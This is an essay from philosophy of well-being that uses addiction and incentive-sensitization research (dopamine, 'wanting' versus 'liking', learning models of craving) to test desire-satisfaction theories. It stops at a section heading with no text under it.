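# Addiction and sensitized craving as a test of desire-satisfaction theories of well-being

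## What do desire-satisfaction theories claim, and why does addiction test them?

Desire-satisfaction theories are theories of well-being, or what makes a life go well for the person living it. According to these theories, it is good in itself for a person to get what they want and bad in itself for them not to. Writers often name Thomas Hobbes as an early adherent, but the view took hold only in the twentieth century, perhaps most deeply among economists. It is now one of the leading accounts of well-being.

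Addiction is a standard case against desire-satisfaction theories. Someone addicted to a drug may want it more urgently than most people ever want anything, get it every day, and seem no better off. This is hard to explain if getting what one wants is what makes a life go well.

In this debate, well-being includes more than health, but not everything one might admire in a life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* gives the example of a donation to charity. The donation may be morally good and good for its recipients, but it is still an open question whether it was good for the donor.

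### The simplest theory

Chris Heathwood (2005), in *The Problem of Defective Desires*, builds the simplest version of desire-satisfaction theory from three claims. First, getting something one wants for its own sake is good in itself for one, and failing to get it is bad in itself for one. Second, how good or bad this is depends on the strength of the desire. Third, how well a life or any period of it goes is the total of its satisfactions minus its frustrations. If a man satisfies a desire of strength 6 one afternoon but fails to satisfy two others of strength 2 each, his afternoon comes out at plus 2. Derek Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, pointed out that the choice of unit makes no difference, provided the strengths of different desires can be compared.

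The words "for its own sake" are there to keep out desires for mere means. Heathwood, in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (2016), imagines a woman who wants snow in the mountains only because she has a skiing trip coming up. She has to cancel the trip, and then it snows. She has got what she wanted and is no better off, so most desire theorists count only desires for things as ends. (Heathwood has some doubts about this filter. A father who longs to see top marks on his son's report card plausibly gains something when they arrive, even if he wants them only for what they will lead to.)

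In these theories, a benefit is something good in itself, meaning that it makes a life better whatever it leads to. A salary, by contrast, is good for what it buys. One can test whether something is good in itself by comparing two lives that are exactly alike except that only one contains it, and asking whether that life is better.

In these theories, a desire is satisfied when the desired thing happens, whether or not the person feels satisfied. *Attraction, Aversion, and Asymmetrical Desires*, a paper in *Ethics*, gives the example of a gardener who wants some tulips to survive the winter. If they survive, the gardener's life goes better in proportion to the strength of the desire.

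Desire-satisfaction theories can have odd results. Parfit imagined meeting a stranger with an apparently fatal disease, strongly wanting the stranger to recover, and never learning that the stranger did. It is hard to believe that the recovery made the well-wisher's life go better. Some desire theorists have responded by counting only desires about one's own life, others by counting only satisfactions the person is aware of. Heathwood also required that the person still have the desire when its object arrives, but even then he thought the simple theory was probably false because of cases like the stranger's. None of these restrictions excludes an addict's craving. The craving is for something in the addict's own life, the addict knows they have got it, and the craving can still be there when the drug arrives.

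### What speaks for the theory

Parfit sorted theories of well-being into three kinds, a division that has become standard. Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that it contains more pleasure than pain. Objective-list theorists hold that certain things, such as knowledge or friendship, are good for people whether or not they want them. Desire theories are the third kind. A drug that someone craves but does not enjoy doesn't give the first two kinds of theory much trouble. The hedonist finds no pleasure to count, and the list theorist need not put drug-taking on the list. The desire theorist, however, seems to have a reason to call the drug a benefit.

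One reason to hold a desire theory is that some cases are difficult for hedonism. Parfit takes one from James Griffin. Near the end of his life, Freud refused painkillers because he preferred thinking in torment to being confusedly euphoric. The drugs would have given him a more pleasant state of mind but, given what he wanted, it is hard to say that they would have given him a better one.

A desire theorist can also accept that different things are good for different people because people want different things. Heathwood imagines twins in a dentist's waiting room. One enjoys the piped music while the other listens to a Mozart piano concerto through headphones, and each wants equally strongly to hear what he is hearing. The second twin isn't necessarily better off during that hour, though Mozart may well be the better music. Nearly everybody wants friendship and knowledge, which may be enough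 to explain why they seem good for everyone.

Another motivation for desire-satisfaction theories comes from Peter Railton, and Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, calls it the most important. Railton holds that whatever is good in itself for a person must have some connection with what that person would find "in some degree compelling or attractive", at least if they were rational and aware of the facts. In *Facts and Values*, Railton (1986) writes that it would be "an intolerably alienated conception" of someone's good to suppose that it might fail to engage them. Fanciullo, in *Alienation, Engagement, and Welfare*, illustrates this engagement requirement with Ann, whose job feels tedious and meaningless, whose family is manipulative, and whose religion only shames her. Work, family and faith are good for many people, but to conclude that they must therefore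 be good for Ann would ignore how she responds to them. Since desiring a thing is the plainest way of finding it attractive, the requirement suggests looking for a person's good among the things they desire.

Philosophers disagree about how strict the requirement is. Dale Dorsey and others hold that a thing can be good for someone only if they value that very thing. Fanciullo finds this too strong, because infants and dogs can fare well or badly without being able to value anything. Fanciullo requires only that having the thing involve some positive feeling, such as enjoyment or longing, and gives yearning for just one more cigarette as one example. On this reading, at least some cravings meet the requirement that makes desire theories attractive, which makes it harder for a desire theorist to dismiss all cravings from the outset.

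On either reading, though, the requirement is only a necessary condition. It rules out goods that fail to engage the person, without implying that everything that engages them is good for them. A list theorist could accept it by holding that friendship benefits only those who also want or enjoy it. According to the simple desire theory, getting something a person wants for its own sake is also enough to benefit them, and addiction threatens this stronger claim.

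Heathwood describes another way of arguing for the theory, which makes the threat matter more. Defenders start from the modest thought that getting what one wants is at least one good thing, hypothesize that it is the only one, and then look for counterexamples. Any support the theory gains this way depends on how well they can deal with the ones they find.

### Corrected desires and whole lives

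Desire theorists disagree about which desires count toward well-being. Actualist theories count the desires a person actually has, while idealized theories count the desires the person would have if they were better informed, more reflective or otherwise improved. In Heathwood's example, a man badly wants a slice of cherry pie but doesn't know that he has developed a severe allergy to cherries. On a typical idealized theory, the pie does not benefit him, because he probably wouldn't want it if he vividly appreciated what it would do to him. An actualist can reply that the pie is good in itself for him, but that he still shouldn't eat it because being ill will frustrate many of his other desires.

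Desire-satisfaction theories also differ in which desires they count. A summative theory adds up the satisfaction and frustration of all of a person's desires, weighted by strength. A global theory counts only global preferences, which are preferences about one's life, or a part of it, considered as a whole. The results can differ because a person may prefer a life with less satisfaction in it. For example, a couple may expect children to bring years of broken sleep and cancelled evenings, enough that a tally of their daily wants would favor staying childless. They may still prefer the life with children when they consider each life as a whole. On a global theory, that preference makes the life with children better for them, regardless of the tally.

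These versions developed partly in response to problems with earlier ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents addiction as the case that leads desire theorists from a summative theory to a global one. It then motivates the move to an informed theory with the case of a young monk who has lived in a monastery from the earliest age and prefers to stay there because he has no conception of life outside.

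### The argument from addiction

The simple theory is both actualist and summative, and the argument from addiction applies to it most directly. In numbered steps:

1. A person with an addiction strongly wants a drug, and wants it for its own sake.
2. When the person takes the drug, they get what they want.
3. Getting it is, in itself, no benefit to them.
4. On the simple desire theory, getting what one strongly wants for its own sake is always, in itself, a considerable benefit.
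5. So the simple desire theory is false.

The argument needs only one case of addiction that fits the first three premises. For premise 1, *Addiction between compulsion and choice* (Holton and Berridge, 2014) describes people who regard their drug as nasty, damaging and worthless in every respect but still want it, perhaps more intensely than most people ever want anything. A person can want a drug without liking it, so the strength of the want doesn't prove that the drug gives pleasure. Premise 4 merely restates the theory, so the argument depends mainly on premise 3, which is easy to confuse with a much less controversial claim.

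Everyone in this debate agrees that addiction makes people lose their health, money, work and friends. Any theory of well-being can count these harms. Hedonists count them as pain, list theorists as the loss of things on their list, and desire theorists as the frustration of many other desires. Heathwood's example of a thirsty man shows how a desire theorist deals with harmful effects. The man drinks from a polluted river and falls ill. Drinking was bad for him all things considered, since his life would have gone better without it. But in the first few minutes, before the illness sets in, he is better off than he would have been parched and longing for water. Quenching his thirst was therefore good in itself, but the illness outweighed that good.

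If addiction were like the river example, it would not threaten the simple theory, because satisfying a craving would be a real good that is usually outweighed by the harm that follows. Anyone defending premise 3 must argue that satisfying the craving is not in itself good for the person, even when no harm follows. Testing that claim also means setting aside good effects such as relief from withdrawal, which every theory can count as a good. Real cases rarely exclude all these effects, so philosophers have relied on invented ones, above all Parfit's imaginary addictive drug.

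Even in an invented case, a reader may recoil for reasons unrelated to well-being. Heathwood points out that people also judge lives by other standards, such as dignity, virtue and achievement, and that a life can score badly on all of these and still go well for the person who lives it. A life devoted to satisfying a craving may therefore seem a waste even if satisfying the craving does the person some good. But the objector could rely on a weaker premise, that satisfying an overwhelming craving does the person only a little good. That would already be a problem for the simple theory, on which satisfying a stronger desire brings a greater benefit.

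Some desire theorists deny premise 1. Heathwood distinguishes being disposed to go after a thing from being genuinely attracted to it, and holds that only the latter matters to well-being. A person whom the drug merely compels does not want it in that sense. Whether this denies premise 1 or revises the theory depends on what one takes "want" to mean. One could also deny premise 1 by arguing that the person wants the drug only as a means to pleasure or relief. If the pleasure they were after never comes, premise 2 fails as well, because they have not got what they wanted. Another reply is to deny premise 3 and accept that the satisfaction is good for the person. Heathwood does this for cases in which the drug holds real appeal and has no bad side effects.

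Theorists who give the remaining replies accept that the simple theory is false and replace it with a desire theory that lacks premise 4. On some of these theories, a craving counts only if the person endorses it. On others, it counts only if the person would still have it if fully informed. On still others, the person's preference about their life as a whole takes priority over the craving. These theorists must then explain why their restriction excludes the craving without also excluding ordinary desires whose satisfaction plainly does people good.

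## Can someone want a drug intensely without liking it much?

Brain research has found that in rats, and to some extent in people, wanting a reward and liking it depend on different processes, and drugs can increase the wanting without changing the liking. This makes it harder to answer the argument from addiction by saying that people want drugs only for the pleasure they give.

Much of the evidence comes from work on incentive-sensitization theory, which the psychologists Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge proposed in 1993. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) describes the problem they saw with the usual explanation of addiction, that people start taking drugs for pleasure and keep taking them to avoid withdrawal. Nicotine isn't strongly pleasurable, cocaine causes only weak withdrawal, and people who have been through detoxification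 often relapse months or years later, long after withdrawal has ended.

### How drugs sensitize "wanting"

The best-known effect of repeated drug use is tolerance, in which the same dose does less and less. But some of a drug's effects grow stronger with repeated use, which is called sensitization. In the 1980s, researchers who repeatedly gave rats drugs such as amphetamine and cocaine found that the same dose made the animals more and more active. It also released more and more dopamine, a chemical messenger, in the striatum, a region deep in the brain that helps control movement and motivation.

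Sensitization depends on the pattern of use. Rats that take cocaine in short binges with pauses between them sensitize more than rats with continuous access for six hours or more a day, and Robinson and Berridge think that most people's drug use looks more like the binges. How strongly an individual sensitizes also varies a great deal with genes, sex, hormones and history of stress. Sensitization can last for months or years after the last dose, in people as well as in rats. Tolerance and withdrawal can hide it for the first days or weeks after heavy use stops, which may be why craving for a drug is sometimes stronger after a month without it than after a few days.

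Most neuroscientists at the time believed that dopamine produced the pleasure of rewards. If so, sensitized users should enjoy their drug more than before and need less of it, but this is not what happens in addiction. Robinson and Berridge proposed that dopamine instead produces incentive salience, a process that makes a reward, or anything the brain associates with it, attract attention and prompt pursuit. They call this process "wanting", in quotation marks, because it can happen without the person being aware of it. Wanting in the ordinary sense is a desire for something the person could name. Similarly, liking is the pleasure a reward gives, and "liking" is a measurable reaction that researchers take as a sign of that pleasure.

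These claims imply that a susceptible person who keeps using a drug will come to "want" it more and more, whether or not they come to like it more. The increase shows mainly when something reminds them of the drug, because a sensitized dopamine system overreacts to cues rather than being overactive all day. A cue can be the equipment they use, the place where they take the drug, or a vivid mental picture of taking it. Urges therefore come in bursts, and stress or excitement can make them stronger. Flight attendants who smoke usually feel no craving during most of a long flight, when they can't smoke, and begin to feel it as the flight nears its end. Some drug users find themselves picking up pebbles that look like lumps of the drug, which they call "chasing ghosts".

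### Rats that like sugar but will not eat it

If dopamine produces "wanting" and not liking, an animal without dopamine should still enjoy food but do nothing to get it. To test this, researchers need a measure of pleasure that doesn't depend on the animal's efforts, so they use its facial expressions. Human babies lick their lips at a sweet taste and gape at a bitter one, and rats do much the same.

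Berridge and Robinson (1998), in *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, used a toxin that kills dopamine neurons to remove up to 99% of the dopamine from rats' striatum, including the nucleus accumbens, which is especially important for reward. Rats in this condition can still walk, chew and swallow, but they ignore food right in front of them and will starve unless someone feeds them. When the researchers put sugar solution or bitter quinine into their mouths, however, the rats made the same faces as normal rats.

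The rats' facial reactions could still change, so they weren't just fixed reflexes. After taste-aversion training, in which an animal learns to associate a taste with feeling ill, the rats began to gape at a sweet taste they had "liked" before. Diazepam, a sedative that makes food taste better to rats without acting through dopamine, increased their "liking" reactions, as it does in other rats. They could still learn to dislike a taste or come to like one more, but they had lost any inclination to go and get food. In normal rats, "liking" seems to depend on much smaller sites in the brain. Injecting an opioid into one of these, a spot of about a cubic millimeter in the nucleus accumbens, doubles or triples the "liking" reactions to sugar.

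A rat's face doesn't prove that the rat feels pleasure, but people show a similar pattern. Robinson and Berridge cite experiments in which suppressing people's dopamine reduced how much they wanted rewards, including drugs, but not how much they liked them. Patients with Parkinson's disease, which destroys dopamine neurons, give normal ratings to sugar and milkshakes even when they have become apathetic about such rewards.

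### More "wanting" without more liking

The dopamine-depleted rats show that liking can persist without "wanting". The key question for addiction is whether "wanting" can increase without a matching increase in liking.

*Intra-Accumbens Amphetamine Increases the Conditioned Incentive Salience of Sucrose Reward* (2000) describes an experiment in which rats learned that pressing a lever earned sugar pellets and, separately, that a light meant free pellets. Researchers then injected amphetamine, which releases dopamine, into the nucleus accumbens and let the rats press the lever with no sugar available. The drug made the rats press more when the light came on, but it did not increase their "liking" for sugar.

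Peciña and colleagues (2006), in *Nucleus accumbens corticotropin-releasing factor increases cue-triggered motivation for sucrose reward*, used sounds as cues and measured when the extra pressing happened. Amphetamine tripled the bursts of pressing during the 30-second cue and the 30 seconds after it. At other times the rats pressed no more than usual, even though the drug was still acting on their brains, so it had not just made them restless. They also weren't getting any sugar, so they could not have been pressing more because it now tasted better.

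Those rats were pursuing something they liked, but in *Wanting what hurts*, Nguyen and Berridge (2025) got rats to pursue something painful. They made neurons in the rats' central amygdala, another region that gives things motivational importance, respond to laser light. Then they put each rat in a chamber with a metal rod that gave electric shocks, and turned on the laser whenever the rat was within two centimeters of the rod.

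Control rats, whose neurons did not respond to the laser, touched the rod about three times on the first day, kicked bedding toward it, and then kept away. By the third day they averaged less than one shock. The stimulated rats received about 14 shocks a day, roughly eight times as many as the controls. When the researchers put a barrier in front of the rod, these rats climbed over it and got shocked about ten to twelve times in 20 minutes. They also worked to hear a sound that had accompanied the shocks. Their contacts with the rod fell to less than a quarter of the earlier level on a day when the laser was left off, and rose again when the researchers turned it back on.

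Nguyen and Berridge think it unlikely that the rats kept returning to the shock rod mainly because the stimulation dulled the pain. The rats still often flinched at the shocks, and they began to avoid the rod almost as soon as the laser was off, as if they had already learned that it hurt. They also don't seem to have been putting up with the shocks to get the laser. They could have had the laser without the shocks by sitting beside the rod and not touching it, but none did. A harmless dummy rod that also turned on the laser attracted them no more than it attracted the controls, and some of the rats that kept returning to the shock rod made no effort to get the laser when it was available on its own.

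Nguyen and Berridge caution that the rats may have "wanted" the rod, which had become an attractive cue, and not the shocks, which may have been as unpleasant as ever. The experiment does show that "wanting" can attach to an object that gives an animal only pain. But this required direct stimulation of the brain at just the right moments, and most of the effect vanished when the stimulation stopped, whereas a sensitized craving is supposed to last for years.

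*Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* (2025) raises a more general version of this worry. It argues that wanting normally depends on how rewarding a thing is, and that exceptions often come from artificial interference with dopamine. This is a fair criticism of the animal experiments, but it is less of a problem for applying them to addiction, since drugs such as cocaine and amphetamine interfere with dopamine too. The paper lists addiction to these drugs among the possible exceptions.

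### Choosing cocaine without noticing it

Robinson and Berridge describe an experiment by Marian Fischman and Richard Foltin in which cocaine users could press either of two buttons for an intravenous infusion. On one day, one button delivered salt water and the other a dose of cocaine so low that it caused no pleasure, arousal or change in the heart or circulation that the researchers could detect. The users said that both buttons gave placebo, and often insisted that they were trying the two equally, but they pressed the cocaine button more. In a similar experiment, opioid users worked for a very low dose of morphine that they took to be a placebo, although they wouldn't work for a real placebo.

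These people pursued a drug that gave them no pleasure they could report. But they weren't aware of wanting it either, and pressing one button more often than another doesn't amount to an overwhelming urge. The experiment therefore doesn't show what the argument from addiction requires, which is someone who intensely desires a drug without liking it much, unless unconscious "wanting" is itself a kind of desire, which philosophers dispute.

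More often, "wanting" comes with a conscious craving, and the craving matters to what people do. In a pooled analysis that Robinson and Berridge cite, each one-unit increase in measures of craving and exposure to cues was associated with more than double the odds of later drug use or relapse.

### Parkinson's patients and the figure of 45%

Doctors often treat Parkinson's disease with dopamine agonists, drugs that stimulate dopamine receptors directly. Some patients who take them begin to gamble, shop, eat or pursue sex compulsively, sometimes with no history of doing so. Robinson and Berridge write that up to 45% of medicated patients may experience strong new urges of this kind.

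The figure comes from Corvol and colleagues (2018), in *Longitudinal analysis of impulse control disorders in Parkinson's disease*. According to MDedge's *Impulse control disorders in Parkinson's patients may be higher than thought*, they studied 411 patients who had had the disease for at most five years when the study began. About 46% developed at least one such disorder over five years, in a group with a high rate of agonist use. Fewer patients have a disorder at any one time. The share was between 26.5% and 29.3% in the ICARUS study, which *Risk factors for impulse control disorders and related behaviors in Parkinson's disease* describes as one of the largest of its kind. In Luxembourg, Binck, Pauly and colleagues (2020), in *Contributing Factors and Evolution of Impulse Control Disorder*, found signs of a disorder in 15.4% of patients taking agonists and 6.9% of those not taking them.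 A Brazilian study, *Prevalence and clinical characteristics of impulse control disorder* (2026), reports a figure close to Corvol's, 42 of 90 patients, but it counts anyone who reported symptoms on a screening questionnaire.

The drugs seem to cause much of this. Among the patients Corvol and colleagues followed, the disorders were about four times as common in those who had ever taken an agonist as in those who never had. They were also more common after higher doses and longer treatment, and they gradually went away when patients stopped taking the drugs.

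These percentages don't show how many patients want something without liking it, since a patient who binges on food may also enjoy it. Better evidence comes from patients who crave L-dopa, the standard medicine for Parkinson's disease. They take much more of it than their doctors prescribe, and some visit several neurologists to get extra prescriptions. According to Robinson and Berridge, these patients don't necessarily like the medicine more than other patients do. In a brain-scan study of such patients, those whose brains released more dopamine after a dose reported wanting the drug more compulsively, but they did not report liking it more.

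### Does the pleasure fade?

Incentive-sensitization theory requires only that the gap between "wanting" a drug and liking it grows, which can happen while liking stays the same. People often describe addiction as fading pleasure and growing craving, and many suppose that the theory predicts this. But Robinson and Berridge hold that there is little evidence that liking usually declines, and they said so in their original 1993 paper. They accept some of the blame for the misunderstanding, because a figure in that paper showed liking falling moderately as "wanting" rose. They had drawn it that way to accommodate colleagues who took rising doses as a sign of fading pleasure. But rising doses may have other explanations, such as a person becoming tolerant of a drug's unpleasant or disabling effects and so being able to take more of it.

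The most extensive test of this in people, reported in *Subjective Responses to Alcohol in the Development and Maintenance of Alcohol Use Disorder* (King, Vena and colleagues, 2021), followed 190 light and heavy drinkers in Chicago for ten years. They were aged 21 to 35 when recruited. Each attended two laboratory sessions, drinking a substantial dose of alcohol in one and a placebo in the other, without knowing which was which. Several times in each session, they rated how much they liked the effects and how much they would like more of what they had drunk. The researchers invited them back to repeat the sessions after five years and again after ten. By the end, 39 of them, or 21%, had an alcohol use disorder.

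These 39 people's desire for more alcohol grew over the decade relative to the rest of the group's. They liked alcohol's effects more than the others did at both the start and the end. Their liking also rose slightly relative to the others', but the increase was not statistically significant, and the researchers describe liking as high and stable throughout.

This is good evidence that the pleasure doesn't have to fade, but weaker evidence that only the wanting grows. The estimated increase in liking was about half the size of the increase in wanting, and with only 39 people, around half of them mild cases, the study could have missed a modest increase in liking. Participants also rated how much they felt they wanted more alcohol, which is at best an indirect measure of "wanting" in Robinson and Berridge's sense.

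*The Role of Impulsivity and Reward Deficiency in “Liking” and “Wanting”* (File, Bőthe and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar pattern in an online survey of 749 adults in Hungary, which covered alcohol, nicotine, cannabis, other drugs and ten activities such as gambling and shopping. People with heavier or more troublesome use "wanted" the thing more but did not like it more. The researchers surveyed each person only once, so they could not see how anyone had changed. They also measured "wanting" by how much willpower people thought they would need to resist. This measure is doubtful because someone determined to give up drinking might report needing a lot of willpower against a fairly ordinary urge.

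Researchers still have not agreed on how to measure wanting or liking in people. File and colleagues cite a review of 84 publications that used measures including physical effort, brain scans and questionnaires, and they describe the human results as contradictory.

### Recent tests and a missing dopamine response

Some newer studies follow people while they drink in daily life. King and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Assessment of Alcohol Reward, Stimulation, and Negative Affect*, asked 221 people, with and without alcohol use disorder and depression, to rate alcohol's effects repeatedly over three hours of drinking. Psychiatric News (2025) reports that people with both conditions still felt a great deal of pleasure, even though they are the group most likely to drink for relief alone, if anyone does. *Using Mobile Technology to Study Episodes of Alcohol Self-Administration in Daily Life*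 (2026), a review of similar studies, reports that liking and the desire for more both increase during bouts of heavy drinking. Liking and wanting therefore tend to go together over a single evening, and researchers have to look for any gap between them over years of use.

People can also report wanting something less without reporting that they like it less. In a taste test reported in *Blunted anticipation, but not consummation, of food rewards in depression* (2026), patients with depression who were shown food in advance wanted it less than other people did, but did not rate their liking for it any lower. This shows that people can give different answers about how much they want a thing and how much they like it, although the study did not test addiction.

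The evidence on opioids is more troublesome for the theory. Robinson and Berridge (2026), in *Can the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction incorporate addiction to opioid drugs?*, discuss two brain-scan studies that seem to count against it. In one, people addicted to heroin received 50 milligrams of it intravenously and felt a euphoric high, but the scans detected no dopamine release in the striatum. In the other, by the same research group, the scans detected no release when people expected heroin or when cues made them crave it.

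Robinson and Berridge reply that the participants had been taking methadone, a substitute opioid, until 24 hours before the scan, and that sensitization may be hidden so soon after the last dose. They also point out that the scans are insensitive, because it can take a fivefold increase in dopamine to change the reading by 10%. Other researchers have detected dopamine release after opioids in people who were not dependent on them.

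The heroin results support one part of Robinson and Berridge's theory, since people felt euphoric without any measurable release of dopamine. The lack of a dopamine response during craving is a bigger problem, and there are too few studies to show whether it is real or a limitation of the method. If it is real, Robinson and Berridge are wrong about what drives craving for heroin. The argument from addiction could still hold, because it requires only that people can want a drug out of proportion to the pleasure they get from it, whichever chemical produces the craving.

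### How many people are like this?

Most people who try a drug do not become addicted to it. Robinson and Berridge cite estimates that 25–40% of people who try heroin become addicted, and that fewer than 4% of patients prescribed opioids for pain develop problematic use. Many people who abuse drugs in their late teens or twenties stop on their own by their thirties or forties.

Robinson and Berridge suspect that many of these people never became strongly sensitized. People take drugs to fit in, to enjoy themselves or to feel less anxious, and these reasons may fully explain why many of them use drugs. The theory is about a narrower group, whose urges to take a drug remain intense even when they sincerely want to stop, are no longer in withdrawal and don't expect to enjoy it much. The estimates don't show how large that group is, but the argument from addiction requires only one case.

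### When liking is stable, reduced or absent

Even among people whose wanting has outgrown their liking, it matters how much liking remains.

Liking may be stable, as it seems to have been in the ten-year study of drinkers. Satisfying the craving then brings pleasure, so a hedonist and a desire theorist can agree that it does the person some good, but they disagree about how much. Suppose someone's desire for a drink doubles in strength over ten years, while the pleasure of the drink stays the same. On the simple desire theory, each drink now benefits the person twice as much as before, whereas for a hedonist the benefit of the drink itself hasn't changed.

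Liking may also decline slightly. Robinson and Berridge think some people with addictions would report this, even if most would not. If their desire for the drug has grown in the meantime, hedonism implies that each dose does them less good than it once did, while the simple desire theory implies that it does them more.

Finally, the person may not like the drug at all. This case is the clearest test of the simple desire theory because, apart from any relief, the only possible benefit left is the satisfaction of the desire. It also has the least human evidence. The rats that kept going back to the shock rod show that a brain can be made to "want" something that gives no pleasure. Robinson and Berridge suspect that a few people no longer get significant pleasure from the drugs they want, and they think that wanting a drug without liking it at all may be possible in a few extreme cases.

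## Is a craving a mistaken forecast, an escape from distress, a habit, or a separate motive?

When someone wants a drug far more than they like it, the implications for desire-satisfaction theories depend on what produces the craving. The person may overestimate how good the drug will be, in which case a desire theorist can say that they want a pleasure they never get. They may feel wretched without the drug, in which case taking it does them some good by bringing relief. Or they may take it out of habit, without strongly wanting it at all. The argument from addiction is hardest to answer if the craving doesn't depend on expecting anything good from the drug, which some neuroscientists think is possible.

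### A forecast that keeps rising

According to one theory, addiction is a fault in how the brain learns to predict rewards. Suppose a light always comes before a sip of juice worth 10 units to a monkey. On the first trial the monkey expects nothing, so the prediction error (what it gets minus what it expected) is 10. If it raises its expectation by half of each error, it expects 5 the next time, then 7.5, then 8.75. As the expectation approaches 10, the error approaches zero and learning stops.

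Dopamine neurons seem to signal this error. In monkeys, they fire at first when juice arrives, but after training they fire at the cue and no longer respond to juice the monkey fully expects.

Addictive drugs raise dopamine directly, however well the brain has predicted them. Redish (2004), in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry*, built this into a learning model by adding a term for the extra dopamine. Leaving out delays, the rule for the prediction error δ is:

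$$\delta = \max\big(r + V_{\text{next}} - V_{\text{now}} + D,\; D\big)$$

Here r is the drug's actual reward, V_next is the value of the situation that follows, V_now is the current prediction, and D is the dopamine the drug adds. After each dose, the prediction rises by some fraction of δ.

The prediction keeps rising because the "max" in the rule stops the error from falling below D, the boost from the extra dopamine. Without the "max", if a drug worth 10 came with a boost of 2 and nothing of value followed, the prediction would settle at 12, where the error is 10 − 12 + 2 = 0. With the "max", the error at 12 is still 2, so the next dose raises the prediction to 13, the one after that to 14, and so on. The drug always registers as better than expected, and the model chooses it more and more often over other rewards.

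*Generalized cue reactivity in rat dopamine neurons after opioids* (2025) calls this runaway learning a leading hypothesis about why drug cues affect people so strongly. Some direct evidence supports it. Clark (2014), in *Disordered gambling*, cites recordings from animals giving themselves cocaine, in which dopamine rose both at the cue and when the drug arrived, as Redish's model requires. Results from tests in people have been less clear.

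Clark also objects that the model makes addiction depend on a drug's direct effect on dopamine, although people become addicted to gambling too. *Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for addiction* (2021) offers a possible answer. It simulates a person who has long pursued a reward without ever resisting. When this person begins to resist but sometimes gives in, reaching the reward produces a large positive error every time. The simulation shows that such an error could arise without a drug, but not that it does so in gamblers.

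Another difficulty is an effect called blocking. If a rat already knows that a light predicts food, and a tone then starts to accompany the light, the rat learns little about the tone because the food is no surprise. Under Redish's rule a drug is always a surprise, so the rat should learn about the tone if the light predicted a drug instead. *A neurocomputational model for cocaine addiction* (Dezfouli et al., 2009) revises the model so that long drug use raises the level of reward the brain treats as normal, and this version predicts that blocking does occur with cocaine.

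### Is the inflated value a belief?

In Redish's model, the brain stores too high a value for the drug. Levy (2014), in *Addiction as a disorder of belief*, goes further and claims that the person believes the drug is better than it is. In Levy's account, people with addictions sincerely judge most of the time that they should abstain. A drug cue creates a large mismatch with that judgment, and the brain reduces the mismatch by revising the judgment. For a while, they believe that taking the drug is the best thing to do, all things considered. Later, in other surroundings, they again judge that they should abstain.

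Levy's main behavioral evidence is that getting an illegal drug takes planning. A person may have to find money, contact a dealer, drive to a meeting and look for somewhere private. An irresistible urge might explain the last step, but it is hard to see how it could explain all of them. People also respond to ordinary incentives. Gibson (2024), in *The Science and Moral Psychology of Addiction*, cites studies of doctors in treatment for addiction who were tested at random and faced losing their jobs if they relapsed. Between 80% and 90% of them stayed abstinent.

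This evidence shows that people often act on reasons when they seek drugs, but a person can have a reason to pursue something without believing that it is best. Someone who gives in to a craving may plan the purchase carefully while thinking it a mistake. Levy's explanation of how the judgment shifts also depends on a general theory that the brain works to reduce prediction errors, which Levy admits is still somewhat speculative.

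Gibson points out that people with addictions often report wanting a drug that they know won't be pleasant. If they are right about themselves, the stored value can't simply be their opinion of the drug. Keramati and Gutkin (2012) offer a learning model that allows for this in *Drug-dominated dopamine circuits spiral addicts down to a cognitive/behavioral conflict*. In their model, the brain evaluates actions at several levels, from abstract plans down to habits. Drugs gradually inflate the values at the lower levels, while the value at the abstract level can stay low. The person then seeks the drug despite correctly thinking it worth little. Addiction still distorts learning in this model, but the desire theorist can no longer blame a false belief.

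### Multiplying a cue's pull

Incentive-sensitization theory needs no inflated prediction at all. Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, put the "wanting" part of the theory into mathematical form. They calculate the pull of a cue from what the brain has learned about it and from the state of the body and brain when the cue appears:

$$\tilde V(s_t) = \kappa\, r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1})$$

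The left side is the cue's incentive salience. On the right, r_t is the learned value of the imminent reward that the cue signals, and the last term is the value of whatever comes later, discounted by γ. The gain factor κ (kappa) stands for the current state. At κ = 1, incentive salience equals the learned prediction. Hunger, a dose of amphetamine or lasting sensitization can raise κ above 1, while eating until full lowers it.

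Suppose the sight of a pipe signals a hit of a drug with a learned value of 4, and nothing of value follows the hit. At κ = 1, the pull is 4. If κ rises to 3, the pull is 12, but the brain still predicts a reward of 4. If the pull of staying sober is 6, the person will abstain when κ is 1 and take the drug when κ is 3, even though they expect no more from it than before.

The gain κ applies only to the imminent reward. The street where the person buys the drug might signal no immediate reward but a dose later, worth 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 after discounting. Its pull is 3.6 whether κ is 1 or 3. The model therefore implies that sensitization mostly strengthens the cues closest to the drug.

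Zhang and colleagues tested this with rats that had learned that two cues in sequence came before sugar. They gave some of the rats a course of amphetamine, waited a month, and recorded from neurons in the ventral pallidum, a region through which many of the brain's reward signals pass. Sensitization and a fresh dose of amphetamine each increased the response to the second cue, which came just before the sugar. On a pure learning account, neither should have raised the cue's value until the rats had experienced the sugar again in their new state and found it better than expected.

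Redish argued that the learning model already included incentive salience, as the high value of a situation that an action can bring about. But as Gibson explains, Berridge and colleagues can reply that amphetamine makes rats respond more to a sugar cue than other rats with exactly the same training do. Differences in learning therefore can't explain the stronger response.

Berridge accepts that dopamine neurons can track prediction errors, and said in an interview with the podcast Hear This Idea (2020) that they follow the learning model "beautifully" when new learning alone determines a reward's value. The two theories differ over what happens when the body's state changes and there has been no chance to learn. Ordinary brain scans of people looking at reward cues often can't settle this. For example, Sambuco and Versace (2026), in *What a stimulus predicts, not what it depicts, determines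 striatal reward signals*, found that the nucleus accumbens responded more to food pictures that predicted a sip of juice than to erotic or gruesome pictures, but both theories predict a strong response to a cue for a real reward.

### Rats that pursued a cue for a disgusting taste

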